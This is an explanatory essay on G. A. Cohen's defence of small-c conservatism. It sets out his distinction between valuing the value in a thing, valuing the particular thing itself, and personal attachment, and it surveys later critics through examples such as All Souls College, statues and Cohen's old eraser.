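# G. A. Cohen's distinction between valuing value and valuing particular things

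## What was G. A. Cohen defending?

Gerald Allan (G. A.) Cohen (1941–2009) was a Canadian-born political philosopher and lifelong socialist. Late in his career he defended what he called conservatism, with a small c, the view that there is reason to keep existing valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. The view depends on a distinction between valuing the value in a thing and valuing the thing itself. Someone who cares only about the beauty in a painting should be glad to exchange the painting for a more beautiful one, but someone who cares about the painting itself has a reason to hesitate. Philosophers have since debated whether there is such a reason, and what it implies for matters as different as old buildings and the technological enhancement of human beings.

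Cohen was an unlikely person to say this. According to The Independent's 2009 obituary, *Professor Jerry Cohen*, he grew up in a communist household in Montreal, the son of a sewing-machine operator and a dress-cutter. He made his name in 1978 with a book defending Marx's theory of history, and spent his later years attacking the standard philosophical justifications of inequality. From 1985 to 2008 he held a chair in social and political theory at All Souls College, Oxford. In *Jerry Cohen*, Rosen (2010) identifies two further convictions that make the late turn less surprising. Cohen thought that works of art are valuable in themselves, independently of human beings. He also thought that there are many values, that they conflict, and that no single theory puts them in order, which allows a philosopher to be an egalitarian about justice and take a different position on things like cathedrals.

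Cohen's essay begins with a joke about his own college. How many Fellows of All Souls does it take to change a light bulb? The answer is "Change?" According to Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to Cohen's posthumous collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a proposal that All Souls accept outside funding moved Cohen to set out the case for conservatism.

According to The Independent, Cohen began circulating a draft around 2004, under the title "A Truth in Conservatism: Rescuing Conservatism from the Conservatives". By November 2007 philosophers were discussing it online. In March 2009, a few months before his death, he sent a finished version to the editors of a volume in honour of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It was published there in 2011 as "Rescuing Conservatism: A Defense of Existing Value". That version replaces All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college, for fear that readers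 would mock the argument as special pleading for an elite institution. For the posthumous collection, Otsuka restored All Souls and a short section on identity and tradition that Cohen had cut, and remarked that he was himself preserving something of value that might otherwise be lost. Later writers cite both versions, and date the collection to either 2012 or 2013.

### Things, their value, and reasons to keep them

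A walled garden is distinct from its beauty, because a different garden could have beauty of the same kind and degree. If a developer cleared the garden and planted another just as lovely, the town would contain as much beauty as before but would have lost the original garden. Philosophers call the garden a bearer of value. In a passage from the draft quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, Cohen drew a comparison with the conservation of energy. He argued that when you destroy a valuable thing and replace it with another of the same value, you conserve the value but not the thing that had it.

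Cohen's main claim concerns final value, which he calls "intrinsic value". Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to. A bus ticket has instrumental value, and nobody minds throwing it away after the journey. A friendship also leads to useful things, such as lifts to the airport, but most people think it worth having for its own sake. Many things, such as a handsome bridge, have both kinds of value. Cohen's main claim gives no reason to keep a corkscrew when a better one is available, unless somebody has become attached to the old one.

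The reason to keep a valuable thing is a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts in favour of an act but other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house, and that morning your father falls ill. You should go to your father, but the promise still has force, so you owe your friend a phone call and perhaps an apology. A pro tanto reason can have effects like these even when it is outweighed, which matters a good deal to Cohen.

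Cohen declined to say how strong the reason is. In the draft he compared himself to someone who cares more about which ingredients belong in a cake than about their proportions. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, admired the paper but objected to this remark, arguing that how much one value weighs against another is surely a philosophical question too. The philosopher Tom Hurka replied in the comments that Cohen had conflated two claims. The first, that philosophers take no interest in how values weigh against each other, is false, since they often compare equality with utility or virtue with pleasure. The second, that they have no special skill at weighing values exactly, may well be true.

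Hurka's weaker claim is enough for Cohen's purposes, but leaving the strength of the reason to preserve a valuable thing unspecified makes the view hard to refute. A defender can always reply that something else outweighed that reason in an apparent counterexample. The best tests are therefore cases where the replacement would be only slightly better and nothing else is at stake.

### The view Cohen opposed

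Value-maximizing consequentialism is the view that an act is right only if no available alternative would produce more total value. Classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness as the only final value, is the best-known version. The general view is appealing because it is hard to see how it could be right to leave the world worse than one could have made it.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, use an imagined case to show what the idea implies. Michelangelo has carved his David from an extremely rare material, and later realises that the same material would have made an even finer statue of Eve. He can still destroy the David and reuse the material. Everyone agrees that the Eve would be better, and he would certainly complete it. Suppose the David has 100 units of value and the Eve would have 101. On the maximizing view he must destroy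 the David, because doing so would raise the total from 100 to 101. The same reasoning would apply again if he later thought of a statue worth 102.

The example doesn't depend on the numbers. Someone who doubts that the value of sculpture comes in units need only accept that one statue could be somewhat better than another. In real life, as a consequentialist may well point out, destroying the David would cause grief, waste effort and risk failure, so it would rarely lead to the better outcome. But this case for sparing the David rests on side effects, and the example excludes them, so the case no longer applies.

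Cohen illustrates the disagreement with two situations. In the first, you can add something worth five units of value to what you already have without losing anything. In the second, you can add something worth ten, but only by destroying something worth five. The net gain is five either way, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one to the other. Cohen's conservative prefers the first because nothing valuable is destroyed.

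Cohen's criticism extends beyond utilitarianism. Pugh and his co-authors report that he thought many theories which recognise several values, or which do not tell us to maximize anything, share the attitude that the bearers of value matter only because of the value they bear and are therefore dispensable.

### A limited bias

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) proposes a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable would replace it. He derives this bias from two ways of valuing a thing, as the particular valuable thing it is and for its special relation to oneself. He also draws, more briefly, on the idea that we must accept some things as given.

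The word "bias" can mislead, since it often means a prejudice. Cohen means a tilt in the scales, and one with limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the posthumous collection, writes the limit as an inequality. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its proposed replacement, and Δ(x) the size of the bias in favour of the existing thing. Then replacement is called for only if

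y − x > Δ(x).

If the David is worth 100 and the bias in its favour is 5, an Eve worth 101 does not justify destroying it, but an Eve worth 120 does. The maximizing view is the special case in which Δ(x) is zero. The formula treats the bias as an amount that can be weighed against value, and Bader doubts that this is the best way to capture Cohen's idea. But it does make clear that Cohen's thesis is modest, since he has to show only that Δ(x) is sometimes greater than zero.

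It also shows that anyone with such a bias will sometimes end up with less value than they could have had. Cohen admitted this. In a line that Bader quotes, he called conservatism an "expensive taste", because those who have it give up some value to preserve the things that are valuable.

Cohen holds that even when the conservative bias is outweighed, the loss remains a loss. A conservative can believe that the new building is the greatest ever put up, and that it was right to build it, and still be distraught at the destruction of the old one. A maximizer who has traded 100 units of value for 120 seems to have nothing to regret. So the conservative and the maximizer can disagree about what to feel even when they agree about what to do.

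Cohen's conservative can welcome good new things as warmly as anybody, and hesitates only when gaining them means losing something valuable that already exists. Quigley (2024) points out in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that the view is not a policy of always keeping things as they are. Cohen thought that every sane person has some bias toward existing valuable things, and Quigley takes this to be an important clue to what kind of view it is. How common the bias is provides weaker evidence for the thesis than it seems to, because people's reluctance to give up what they have does not show that they have good reason to be reluctant.

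### Why injustice falls outside

Cohen confessed to having held strongly conservative opinions for decades, but only "on many matters that are not matters of justice" (quoted in McPherson 2019, *Existential Conservatism*). The restriction fits his thesis that we have reason to keep what is valuable, since an unjust distribution of wealth does not become valuable by lasting a long time. On Cohen's egalitarian view, an inequality that does not come from anyone's choice, fault or desert is unfair. The bias toward existing value gives nobody a reason to preserve such an inequality, so one can consistently want to abolish the privileges of a landed class and keep the parish churches.

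Large-C Conservatives, by which Cohen meant the British Conservative Party and the political right generally, seemed to him to conserve injustice while letting markets destroy the things that deserved conserving. They talk fondly of warm beer and old maids cycling to church, he wrote in the draft, and "then they hand Wal-Mart the keys to the kingdom." He also cited Marx's remark that revolution was necessary to preserve the fruits of civilization from the ravages of capitalism. Cohen conceded that he might be misappropriating the remark, since Marx meant society's level of productive development, not its works of art.

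Eaton (2013), in *The Personal, the Political, and the Intellectual*, objects that Cohen fails to see how deeply injustice is built into what exists. This makes All Souls an awkward example. One commenter on the Crooked Timber post complained that the college's prized independence depends on its investments, so a Marxist was praising an institution that lives on rents. Eaton raises a related worry about neighbourhoods. Cohen allows that people who live in really lousy neighbourhoods may welcome having them replaced, but in London and New York planners and builders have often decided which neighbourhoods were lousy, and poorer residents have lost their homes.

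The principle survives these objections because they do not show that injustice is worth conserving, but they do show that it is hard to apply. When a valuable thing can be separated from an injustice, Cohen's position raises little difficulty, since we can keep the college and change how it gets its money. When the two cannot be separated, there is a pro tanto reason to keep the thing and a reason of justice to let it go, and Cohen's refusal to discuss how much weight each reason has becomes a problem.

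### Conservatism without uncertainty

Political conservatism in the tradition of Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, rests mainly on doubts about what we can know. On this view, society is too complex for anyone to redesign from first principles, and long-standing institutions contain a practical wisdom that nobody can fully put into words, so reform should be gradual. The philosopher C. D. Broad found a weak point in this reasoning in 1913, when he asked why we should suppose that the unforeseen effects of a large change are more likely to be bad than good.

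Cohen's argument does not depend on ignorance of the outcome, so he does not need to answer Broad. In the case of the two statues, everyone knows exactly what will happen, and there is still reason to spare the David. Cohen sounds like Burke in places, as when he writes of our wish to belong to a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right to treat the role of knowledge as the major difference between them.

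The two views also protect different things. A Burkean may defend a clumsy old tax code that nobody admires because it works tolerably well and its replacement might not. Cohen's conservative has no special reason to keep the tax code, but would still object to destroying the David even if the Eve were certain to be as good as promised.

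## How does valuing a particular thing differ from valuing its value?

Suppose two curators look after the same marble statue. Both think it beautiful, protect it from damp, and would be furious with a visitor who scratched it. Then a dealer offers to break up the statue and supply another that is exactly as beautiful. The first curator values the statue only for the beauty in it. She may find the offer a nuisance, but she has nothing to mourn, because the gallery will hold as much beauty as before. The second curator values the statue itself, so he has a reason to regret the exchange even though the amount of beauty stays the same.

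Ordinary care for a valuable thing is consistent with valuing either the thing itself or its value, so nobody could tell the two curators apart by watching them work before the dealer arrives. This is why Cohen relies so heavily on imagined replacements.

Cohen calls the second curator's attitude particular valuing. In a definition that McPherson quotes, a person who has it "values something as the particular valuable thing that it is". Cohen accepts that the statue owes its value to qualities such as its beauty, and if it were hideous and dull, the second curator would have no reason of this kind to keep it. But his admiration for its beauty leads him to value the statue itself, whereas the first curator values it as an instance of beauty and would accept any equal instance in its place.

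Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares the first curator's attitude with one that some scholars find in Plato's *Symposium*. There Diotima argues that all beautiful people share one and the same beauty, so we should love beauty and not the people who have it. Cohen thinks this is the wrong way to care about people or statues, but it is a good way to care about money. In Nebel's example, you pick up a $10 bill from the pavement just as a $10 bill flies out of your own pocket and lands in the hands of the stranger who dropped the first one. Neither of you has anything to regret, since a bill is only good for what it will buy.

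The phrase "valuing the thing itself" is less clear than it looks. In *Engaging with the Past*, a dissertation on the value of historical objects, Matthes (2013) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of love between the focus of an attitude (what you value) and its basis (the features that justify valuing it). If you value the umbrella in your hand as you are about to walk out into the rain, the umbrella is the focus, and the basis is that it will keep you dry. You would still readily swap it for another. Both curators value the same statue, so having a particular thing as the focus of one's valuing can't be what sets the second curator apart. They differ over what they would accept in exchange for the statue, and over whether the exchange would leave anything to regret.

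Cohen's reason for keeping the statue is that it exists and has final value, which is also true of countless other things. The reason can't simply be that it is this statue and no other, because everything is the particular thing it is. But a general reason can still apply to each thing separately, as it does with debts. If you owe Ann and Bob ten pounds each, you have the same kind of reason to pay each of them, but giving Bob twenty pounds does not settle your debt to Ann. Similarly, you can have the same kind of reason to keep each of two statues, but taking good care of one does not make up for destroying the other. Someone can therefore value a thing in Cohen's way even if it is not unique or unusual.

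### Improving All Souls

Cohen's main example is his own college, All Souls, which has no undergraduates and lives on its own investments. A reformer could suggest that it admit undergraduates or take money from outside, as the proposal that provoked Cohen's essay did. The college could also bring its customs into line with those of a modern research university, a possibility Sass discusses in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*. Suppose these reforms would lead the college to produce more and better scholarship. Someone who values All Souls only for its scholarship should agree to them at once.

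Cohen replies that we can love an institution somewhat as we love a person, for what it is as well as for what it produces. Whoever sets its agenda must ask about its goals and how best to reach them, but also "what it, the institution, is", a phrase quoted in *Against Renaming Victoria* (2018), a blog post by an academic at Victoria University of Wellington. The answer lies in the institution's "central organizing self-conception", Cohen's term for the shared understanding of the place around which its members arrange everything else. For All Souls, this would be something like a self-governing society of scholars who answer to no outside funder.

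The self-conception gives a rough test for whether a change destroys a thing or only alters it. Rewiring the library or hiring a new cook would only alter All Souls. Turning it into a conference centre would destroy it, even if the buildings, the name and the bank account survived. The proposal about outside funding was worth arguing over because it falls between these cases. A single grant might change nothing important, but relying on funders who choose the research topics could end the college's independence.

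The dispute in Wellington falls nearer the harmless end. The university's vice-chancellor proposed dropping "Victoria" from its name after 121 years, because people abroad confused it with other universities and a clearer name might help it rise in international rankings. *Against Renaming Victoria* opposes the change on Cohen's grounds, but its author concedes that a new name would hardly destroy the university, and that institutions change all the time while keeping their general character. If the university would survive the change, then valuing it as a particular thing gives little reason to object. Most of the author's case rests on the stories that students and staff have attached to the name, and therefore on people's relation to the university.

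A conservative could answer that the name is itself a valuable thing, and that the change would destroy it. But if each custom of a college is also a separate valuable thing, then every change to the college destroys something valuable, and there is a reason against it. Cohen's test blocks this argument only where the customs have no final value of their own, and some, such as a choir's way of singing a psalm, surely do. So how much the thesis protects depends a good deal on what we count as a thing. Cohen's idea of a self-conception helps us decide this for institutions, but it gives no general answer.

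Nebel raises a different problem. Suppose All Souls takes the outside money, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, and suppose that just afterwards its Fellows can reverse these changes. Cohen would certainly want them to, but his thesis concerns what exists now. If the college survived the changes, its existence is a reason to keep it going, but not to restore its earlier state. If the changes destroyed the college, a new institution has replaced it, and there is a reason to keep that one too, as long as it has some final value. Cohen could reply that the old All Souls was so much better that the difference in value justifies restoring it. That gives the right verdict, but it doesn't rely on loyalty to the original, which one would expect a conservative to appeal to.

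### Statues and paintings

Works of art avoid some of these complications because they have no self-conception to interpret and no output that might rise or fall. If a vandal breaks the nose of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and restorers mend it, the same sculpture exists throughout. If someone grinds it up for its marble, it no longer exists.

In Cohen's central example, someone destroys a fine statue because they must do so to make a somewhat better one. The replacement is only "somewhat" better, so a large gain in beauty does not distort our judgment. The person also makes the exchange "happily", so Cohen is objecting to their attitude as much as to the act. He thinks they treat the statue as a mere vessel of aesthetic value, but that claim needs a separate argument.

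Cohen thinks a fine statue deserves loyalty regardless of its age. In a passage that Matthes quotes, he claims that even if a picture is only five minutes old, there is a reason not to destroy it and use its pigment for a better one. His thesis therefore applies equally to David Hockney's 1960s paintings of swimming pools and to the *Pietà*, which dates from the 1490s. Five centuries of admiration may well add to the value of the *Pietà*, but on Cohen's view there would be reason to preserve it without them.

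Intuitions about such cases differ. Pugh and colleagues vary their story about Michelangelo's *David* so that there is enough of the rare material for both the *David* and the *Eve*. As soon as Michelangelo finishes the *Eve*, he thinks of a still better sculpture, which he can make only by destroying the *Eve*. They find the case for destroying the *Eve* much stronger than the case for destroying the *David*, and they attribute the difference to the *David*'s long history with its admirers. Sass also says that we need not insist on preservation when an artist destroys one painting in the course of making a better one.

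Neither example refutes Cohen, because he claims only that there is a pro tanto reason to keep the newer work, and the artist may have a stronger reason to destroy it. But both weaken his evidence, because our reluctance to replace an artwork is faint when the work has no history, and when the reluctance is strong, the work usually has a history that could explain it. Some reluctance does seem to remain in the case of the new *Eve*, since it would be a little odd for Michelangelo to destroy it without any regret, though he might only regret his wasted labour.

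### Putting numbers on the bias

Bader's inequality shows how the second curator should decide a particular case. Write b for the size of his bias, and suppose that the existing statue is worth 100 and that its replacement would be worth 104. There is then most reason to replace the statue only if

104 − 100 > b,

which means only if b is less than 4. If b is 10, the second curator should keep the statue and forgo four units of beauty. If b is 3, he should accept the replacement, although he still has something to regret.

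These numbers are only illustrative. Cohen gives no figure for b and does not say how b depends on the value of the thing. Bader points out that this dependence matters when we have to choose which existing things to save.

To illustrate Bader's point with numbers, suppose that in a fire you can save either one large painting worth 100 or two small ones. All three already exist, so the bias applies to each. If b is 5 for every valuable thing and the small paintings are worth 49 each, the large painting counts for 105 and the pair for 108. You should then save the pair, even though it is worth only 98. Now suppose that b grows faster than value, for instance as the square of the value divided by 1,000, and that the small paintings are worth 52 each. The large painting counts for 110 and the pair for about 109.4, so you should save the large one, even though the pair is worth 104. For the bias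 to leave all such choices unchanged, b must be a fixed percentage of value.

We can read b in two ways. On the first reading, the existing statue has extra value because it exists, so it is worth 100 + b. On the second, the statue is worth only 100, but a proper response to an existing thing of that value includes some reluctance to give it up. Bader thinks Cohen had the first reading in mind, since Cohen wanted his view to be compatible with consequentialism and treated the value of particular things as something we can weigh against other value. The first reading also suits Cohen's remark, which Matthes quotes, that value is valuable, and "so are particular valuable things".

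The first reading has a problem once the exchange has been made. The new statue now exists too, so it also has extra value. If we assume that this extra value, b, is the same for both statues, the curator looking back has to compare 100 + b with 104 + b, and b cancels out. On Tuesday he therefore has reason to be glad of an exchange he had reason to resist on Monday, though he has learned nothing in between. Bader concludes that Cohen would do better with something like the second reading, on which existing things have a status that we should respect. The curator can then go on regretting the loss of the old statue while being just as reluctant to see anyone break up the new one. However, the bias then fits less easily into a theory on which we should simply bring about as much value as possible.

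### When does the reason apply?

A precise statement of Cohen's thesis has to mention time. Suppose we say only that a valuable thing's existence is a reason to conserve it. A replacement for a statue in a gallery will also exist if someone makes it. If its future existence counted in its favour now, we would have as much reason to favour the replacement as the original, and the thesis would no longer support a bias towards existing things.

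In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien (2021) reconstructs the thesis in a way that prevents this. If a finally valuable thing exists at a time, its existence is a pro tanto reason, at that time, to conserve it. Only the old statue exists on Monday, so only it supplies such a reason then, and on Tuesday only the new one does. O'Brien doubts that Cohen's own cases support this principle over ordinary theories of value, and constructs a different case, Mirrored Histories, meant to support it.

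The principle uses "finally valuable" where Cohen wrote "intrinsic value". Philosophers often reserve "intrinsic" for the value a thing has because of its own internal properties. A principle about intrinsic value in that narrow sense would leave out Nebel's example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People may reasonably want to keep the dress for its own sake, although its value comes from its connection with her and not from the cloth. The principle also uses "conserve", which can require more than not destroying. Cohen thought that the bias sometimes calls for active preservation, so a person may have reason to mend the roof above a fresco as well as to avoid damaging it.

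Tying the reason to a time creates a problem when valuable things have already been lost. Aristotle's *Poetics* is thought to have had a second book, now lost. Nebel imagines that we find a fake second book by the medieval philosopher Averroes, and that we could destroy it and get Aristotle's in return. The fake exists and presumably has some final value, so under O'Brien's principle we have a reason to keep it but none to recover the original. The rock-label All Souls case raised the same problem, and the same answer applies here. We can say that Aristotle's book is worth much more, but not that our loyalty already belongs to it.

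Things that do not exist yet raise a separate difficulty. Suppose a town has signed a contract for a mosaic, and workmen will lay it next year whatever you do. You could bury something under the site today that would crack the mosaic within a decade. Because no mosaic exists yet, the principle gives you no reason of this kind to hold back today. You would have such a reason only next year, when it may be too late. Cohen did not want this result. In a line that Bader quotes, he wrote that "future existents, and not just present ones" can be abused or respected now.

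O'Brien therefore gives an alternative formulation that also covers things that will exist whatever anyone does. It covers the mosaic, because your choice does not affect whether the workmen lay it, but not the dealer's replacement statue, which will exist only if the curators accept his offer. The formulation therefore still distinguishes the statue in the gallery from its possible replacement.

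Bader finds a puzzle in this way of including the future. Suppose that a foundry will melt down a bronze tomorrow whatever we do, and will certainly cast a second bronze from the metal. Both bronzes then exist or will exist independently of our choices. The bias applies equally to each, so Bader infers that it gives us no reason to regret losing the first. Now suppose that we can choose which of two new bronzes the foundry casts. It would be strange if having this choice gave us a reason for regret. But which new bronze will exist now depends on our choice, and it is certain only that one of them will. Bader concludes that the bias, at least for future things, is about whether there will be some such thing and not about any particular thing.

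This would be an embarrassing result for a theory of particular valuing, but the argument's first step is open to question because it assumes that a bias in favour of the second bronze makes up for the loss of the first. The first curator would reason that way. Someone who values the first bronze itself can be sorry to lose it while knowing that a second was always coming, just as a person can grieve for an old dog after the new puppy has arrived. Bader's puzzle is serious for Cohen if the bias is a quantity of extra value, but much less serious if it is a way of responding to each thing.

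### Which valuable things?

O'Brien's principle applies to every finally valuable thing, but implies only that there is some reason to conserve it. Sass formulates a minimal version on which we ought to preserve some existing sources of value even when we could replace them with something of greater value. This version makes a stronger claim about each thing it covers, but does not specify which things those are. Sass regards this as a defect, because without a principle for picking them out, it could be mere chance that one thing deserves preservation and another does not.

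Cohen meant his thesis to apply only to things about which we should not ask only what is the best we can get from them. All Souls is such a thing, but a corkscrew is not. The restriction also deals with an example from Nebel that would otherwise be awkward for the thesis. The pleasure of a warm bath is good for its own sake, but you would have no reason to keep it if you could exchange it for a slightly better sensation. It seems reasonable to ask only how good such a sensation feels.

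Short-lived things are a harder problem for Cohen. He said of bonfires and shooting stars that it is in their nature to change and disappear, and this seems right, since a bonfire frozen in place would hardly be a bonfire. Nebel adds chalk drawings on the pavement. We may be sorry when the rain washes one away, but we have no reason to keep it forever. One explanation is that a permanent chalk drawing would lose part of its charm. Nebel objects that if we let the drawing go for that reason, we seem to care about its value rather than the drawing itself. Cohen's remark about bonfires doesn't help much here, because a chalk drawing under glass would still be the same drawing. He would do better to say that a reason to conserve something need not be a reason to make it last as long as possible, though he would then have to explain how long it should last.

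Matthes raises a more basic objection. He asks why only things with final value should matter as particulars, when we can single out this umbrella as easily as this statue. If the answer is that we don't mind replacing umbrellas, then Cohen has relabelled our intuitions without explaining them. The restriction to things with final value partly answers this, because it is no mistake to treat an umbrella as something to get the most out of. But we still need an independent way to tell which things should be treated as more than that, or we will just list whatever we already wanted to keep.

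Matthes also argues that the thesis covers too much even among things that are valuable for their own sake. Suppose two Warhol prints from the same series are valuable in exactly the same way. You ought to be content with either, yet on Cohen's view each seems irreplaceable. Cohen has a good reply, which draws on Matthes's own distinction between whether one print is an acceptable substitute for the other and whether it would be bad to burn one. If two museums exchange their Warhols, both prints survive, so on Cohen's view someone who values each of them has lost nothing. His thesis applies only when one of the prints is destroyed.

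Matthes's other example is harder for Cohen to explain. You pick some beautiful flowers for someone you love, a child steals them, and you pick another handful just as lovely. You do not seem to have anything to regret. Cohen could reply that you have a reason for regret but it is too small to notice. This works if the bias b shrinks with the value of the thing, because a flower of very little value then carries almost no bias. It does not work if b is the same for everything of final value, because a handful of flowers would then carry a larger total bias than a single great painting. Cohen left the size of the bias open, but this example shows that it cannot be a fixed amount for each valuable thing.

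## How does personal value differ from both?

Cohen kept the same pencil eraser for his whole academic career. By the end it was dingy and no longer square, and he could easily have bought a better one, but he would have hated to lose it. In a passage that Matthes quotes, he says that even a replacement of exactly the same shape and colour would not satisfy him: "I want my eraser, with its history."

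Cohen calls this attitude personal valuing. A person who has it values something "because of the special relation of the thing to that person". Cohen thought the eraser was worth keeping because it had been with him for decades. It has no beauty to admire, so the reason for sparing a fine statue does not apply to it. He thought such attachments meet a human need. In a line that McPherson quotes, he wrote that we need to belong to something and "therefore need some things to belong to us".

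McPherson gives a more common example, in which people could move to a house that is better in many respects but do not want to, because their current house is home. If a new job or a growing family forces them to move, they may be right to go, but they will go mournfully. So the personal reason to keep something is also pro tanto, and here too people can feel regret when something else outweighs it.

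### Four points of comparison

Personal valuing differs in four ways from the attitudes of the two curators. One curator valued only the beauty in the statue, while the other valued the statue itself.

| | Valuing the value in a thing | Particular valuing | Personal valuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the thing have final value? | No, but it must have value of some kind | Yes | No, it may have little value of any kind |
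| Who has the reason? | Anyone | Anyone | Whoever has the special relation to it |
| Does the reason depend on a shared history? | No | No | Usually |
| Would an exact duplicate do? | Yes | Not if the original perishes | No, even if the original survives elsewhere |

Suppose a colleague secretly swaps Cohen's eraser for a perfect copy and keeps the original in a drawer. Both erasers still exist, so someone who cared only that each survived would not object, just as nobody loses anything when two museums exchange their Warhols. But Cohen has lost his eraser. Particular valuing means caring whether the thing continues to exist, and personal valuing means also caring whether one keeps one's connection to it.

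In the table, personal valuing "usually" depends on a shared history because Cohen's definition requires only a special relation. Matthes thinks sentimental attachment takes time, since new things do not yet feel like ours. That seems right for erasers and favourite bars. But parents love a newborn with whom they have hardly any history, and a woman may treasure the watch of a grandfather who died before she was born.

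Other people are not free to throw the eraser away. A cleaner who knows what it means to Cohen has a reason to leave it on the desk, but that reason would lapse if he stopped caring about it. The reason to spare a fine statue is supposed to hold even if nobody is attached to it. Personal valuing is therefore the easier of Cohen's two ideas for utilitarians to accept, since they can count the loss of the eraser as a harm to Cohen.

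### One college, three attitudes

Different people can value the same thing in each of the three ways. A visitor comes to All Souls every term because its lectures are the best she can find, and she would switch to another college without regret if it offered better ones. An admirer in Toronto has never seen All Souls and never will, but he thinks it is good that such a society exists. All Souls has personal value for a fellow who has dined there for thirty years.

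If somebody dissolved All Souls to found a slightly better college, the admirer and the fellow would have something to regret, but the visitor would not. If All Souls instead carried on exactly as before, but the fellow had to leave for an equally good post elsewhere, the fellow would lose a great deal and the admirer would lose nothing.

The fellow may well have all three attitudes at once. He can think the scholarship excellent, think that the college deserves to survive, and be fond of it as his own. If the college changes into something else, these attitudes can differ in what they give him reason to do, since particular valuing gives him no reason to bring the old one back. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted this but saw it as a shortcoming, and hinted at personal value as a way to deal with it. Personal value helps because the fellow's attachment is to the old college and does not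 immediately pass to its successor. But it gives the admirer in Toronto no reason to want the old college back.

The overlap between the attitudes also makes examples hard to interpret. McPherson illustrates particular valuing with a sweetheart, whom nobody would exchange for someone with similar or even better qualities. But one also has a special relation to a sweetheart, so personal valuing could explain the refusal just as well. A cleaner test of particular valuing would involve someone who has no such relation to what they value.

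### A reason for bystanders

Imagine a teenage girl who has a son. If she had waited ten years, she would have had a different child, with a better start in life. Before she became pregnant, anyone might sensibly have advised her to wait. But now that he is here, she loves him, is glad he exists, and would not wish for another child in his place.

If her gladness were only personal valuing, she and others close to the boy would have reason to be glad, but a stranger who heard the story would not. On Cohen's view, even an impartial spectator should be glad that this boy exists. He exists and is valuable, and neither fact depends on who is considering him. Before the boy existed, the spectator had no such reason to be glad.

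The example illustrates Cohen's claim but gives it limited support. He holds that we have reason to preserve what exists and to regret its loss, and nobody is proposing to take the boy away. Being glad that he was born, when a different child could have been born later, is a judgment about the past. A stranger could value the boy fully, and oppose exchanging him for another child, while still thinking that the girl would have done better to wait. The boy is also a person, whose life can go well or badly for him. If that explains the stranger's concern, we can learn little from the example about statues and colleges.

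### Who may value a thing?

Cohen assumes that we can separate reasons that hold for anyone from reasons that hold only for those with a special relation to the thing. Matthes thinks that this line "begins to seem artificial" once we look at things whose value comes from their history. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a woman keeps an ugly bracelet only because a friend gave it to her. Matthes thinks that she values it for its own sake, although its value comes from its relation to the friend. An ancient potsherd from Machu Picchu also owes its value to where it came from, but people with no personal tie to the place can value it. Cohen would have to explain the bracelet by personal valuing. He could not explain the potsherd that way, or by particular valuing if that applies only to things with intrinsic value in the narrow sense. Matthes suggests that a single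 account might cover both the bracelet and the potsherd.

Nebel thinks part of this objection disappears if Cohen's thesis covers anything of final value, since the potsherd can then qualify because of its history, as Princess Diana's dress does. But if the dress has final value because of its relation to Diana, it is not obvious why the eraser should lack final value, given its relation to Cohen. If All Souls put the eraser in a glass case, visitors might think it worth preserving, and personal valuing would begin to look like particular valuing of an ordinary object.

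Cohen could reply that the visitors would value the eraser as a relic of a well-known philosopher, whereas he valued it simply because it was his. On this reply, the same history gives different people different reasons to value the eraser, which is close to what Matthes proposes.

Matthes reaches his proposal by rejecting two accounts of impersonal value, the kind of value that is in some sense for everyone. He draws the first from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, for whom impersonal value is value that we can recognise without relying on any particular person's point of view. Matthes takes this to imply that everyone has a compelling reason to care about whatever has such value. This fits the relief of pain but not Niagara Falls, since no one is required to take an interest in the falls. The second comes from Joseph Raz, who held that everyone must respect valuable things, even those they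 do not personally care about. This fits Niagara Falls, but a stranger also has reason not to destroy a ring that belonged to Matthes's grandfather, so a duty of respect cannot distinguish the falls from the ring.

Matthes asks instead who may appropriately engage with a thing. We engage with something when we respond to it in ways that suit its value, such as by looking at a painting or playing a sport. Niagara Falls has impersonal value because anyone may marvel at it, whereas the ring has personal value because very few people may treasure it for having been his grandfather's. Matthes (2015), in *Impersonal Value, Universal Value, and the Scope of Cultural Heritage*, restates the proposal in terms of reasons. A thing has impersonal value if everyone has some reason to value it, even if that reason isn't compelling.

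An object's value can be impersonal even if people have different reasons to care about it. Being human may be enough to give each of us a reason to care about a prehistoric skeleton. With a more recent object, one person may have a reason because of her ancestry and another because he has studied the period. If everyone has some such reason, the object's value is impersonal. If only some people do, its value falls between the personal value of the ring and the impersonal value of Niagara Falls. Many things have this intermediate kind of value, such as a school whose former pupils grow sentimental about it at a reunion.

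This improves on the table's answer to who has the reason in personal valuing, because one man, a few hundred former pupils or a whole nation may have a special relation to a thing. But Cohen's distinction remains, since it depends on what a reason is based on, not on how many people have it. If every family in a small country lost someone in a war, everyone there may have a reason to keep the war memorial, and each person's reason may still be personal in Cohen's sense. All human beings likewise have a special relation to humanity, and *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* adds a partiality based on that relation to Cohen's conservatism.

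Matthes disagrees with Cohen more deeply about things nobody can reach. He argues there is no reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if no one will ever be able to engage with it. Cohen could hardly accept this, because he thought works of art are valuable independently of human beings. If Matthes is right, even the impartial admirer's reason to preserve a thing depends on someone being able to appreciate it.

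### Accepting the given

Cohen's third idea is that we must accept some things as given and should not try to shape everything to our own purposes. He thinks an attitude of "universal mastery over everything" is repugnant and, at the limit, insane. He says it "violates intrinsic value" and conflicts with our "spiritual requirements", though he does not explain what these are. He sets the topic aside as too deep for the essay, most of which, as Bader notes, is about particular valuing.

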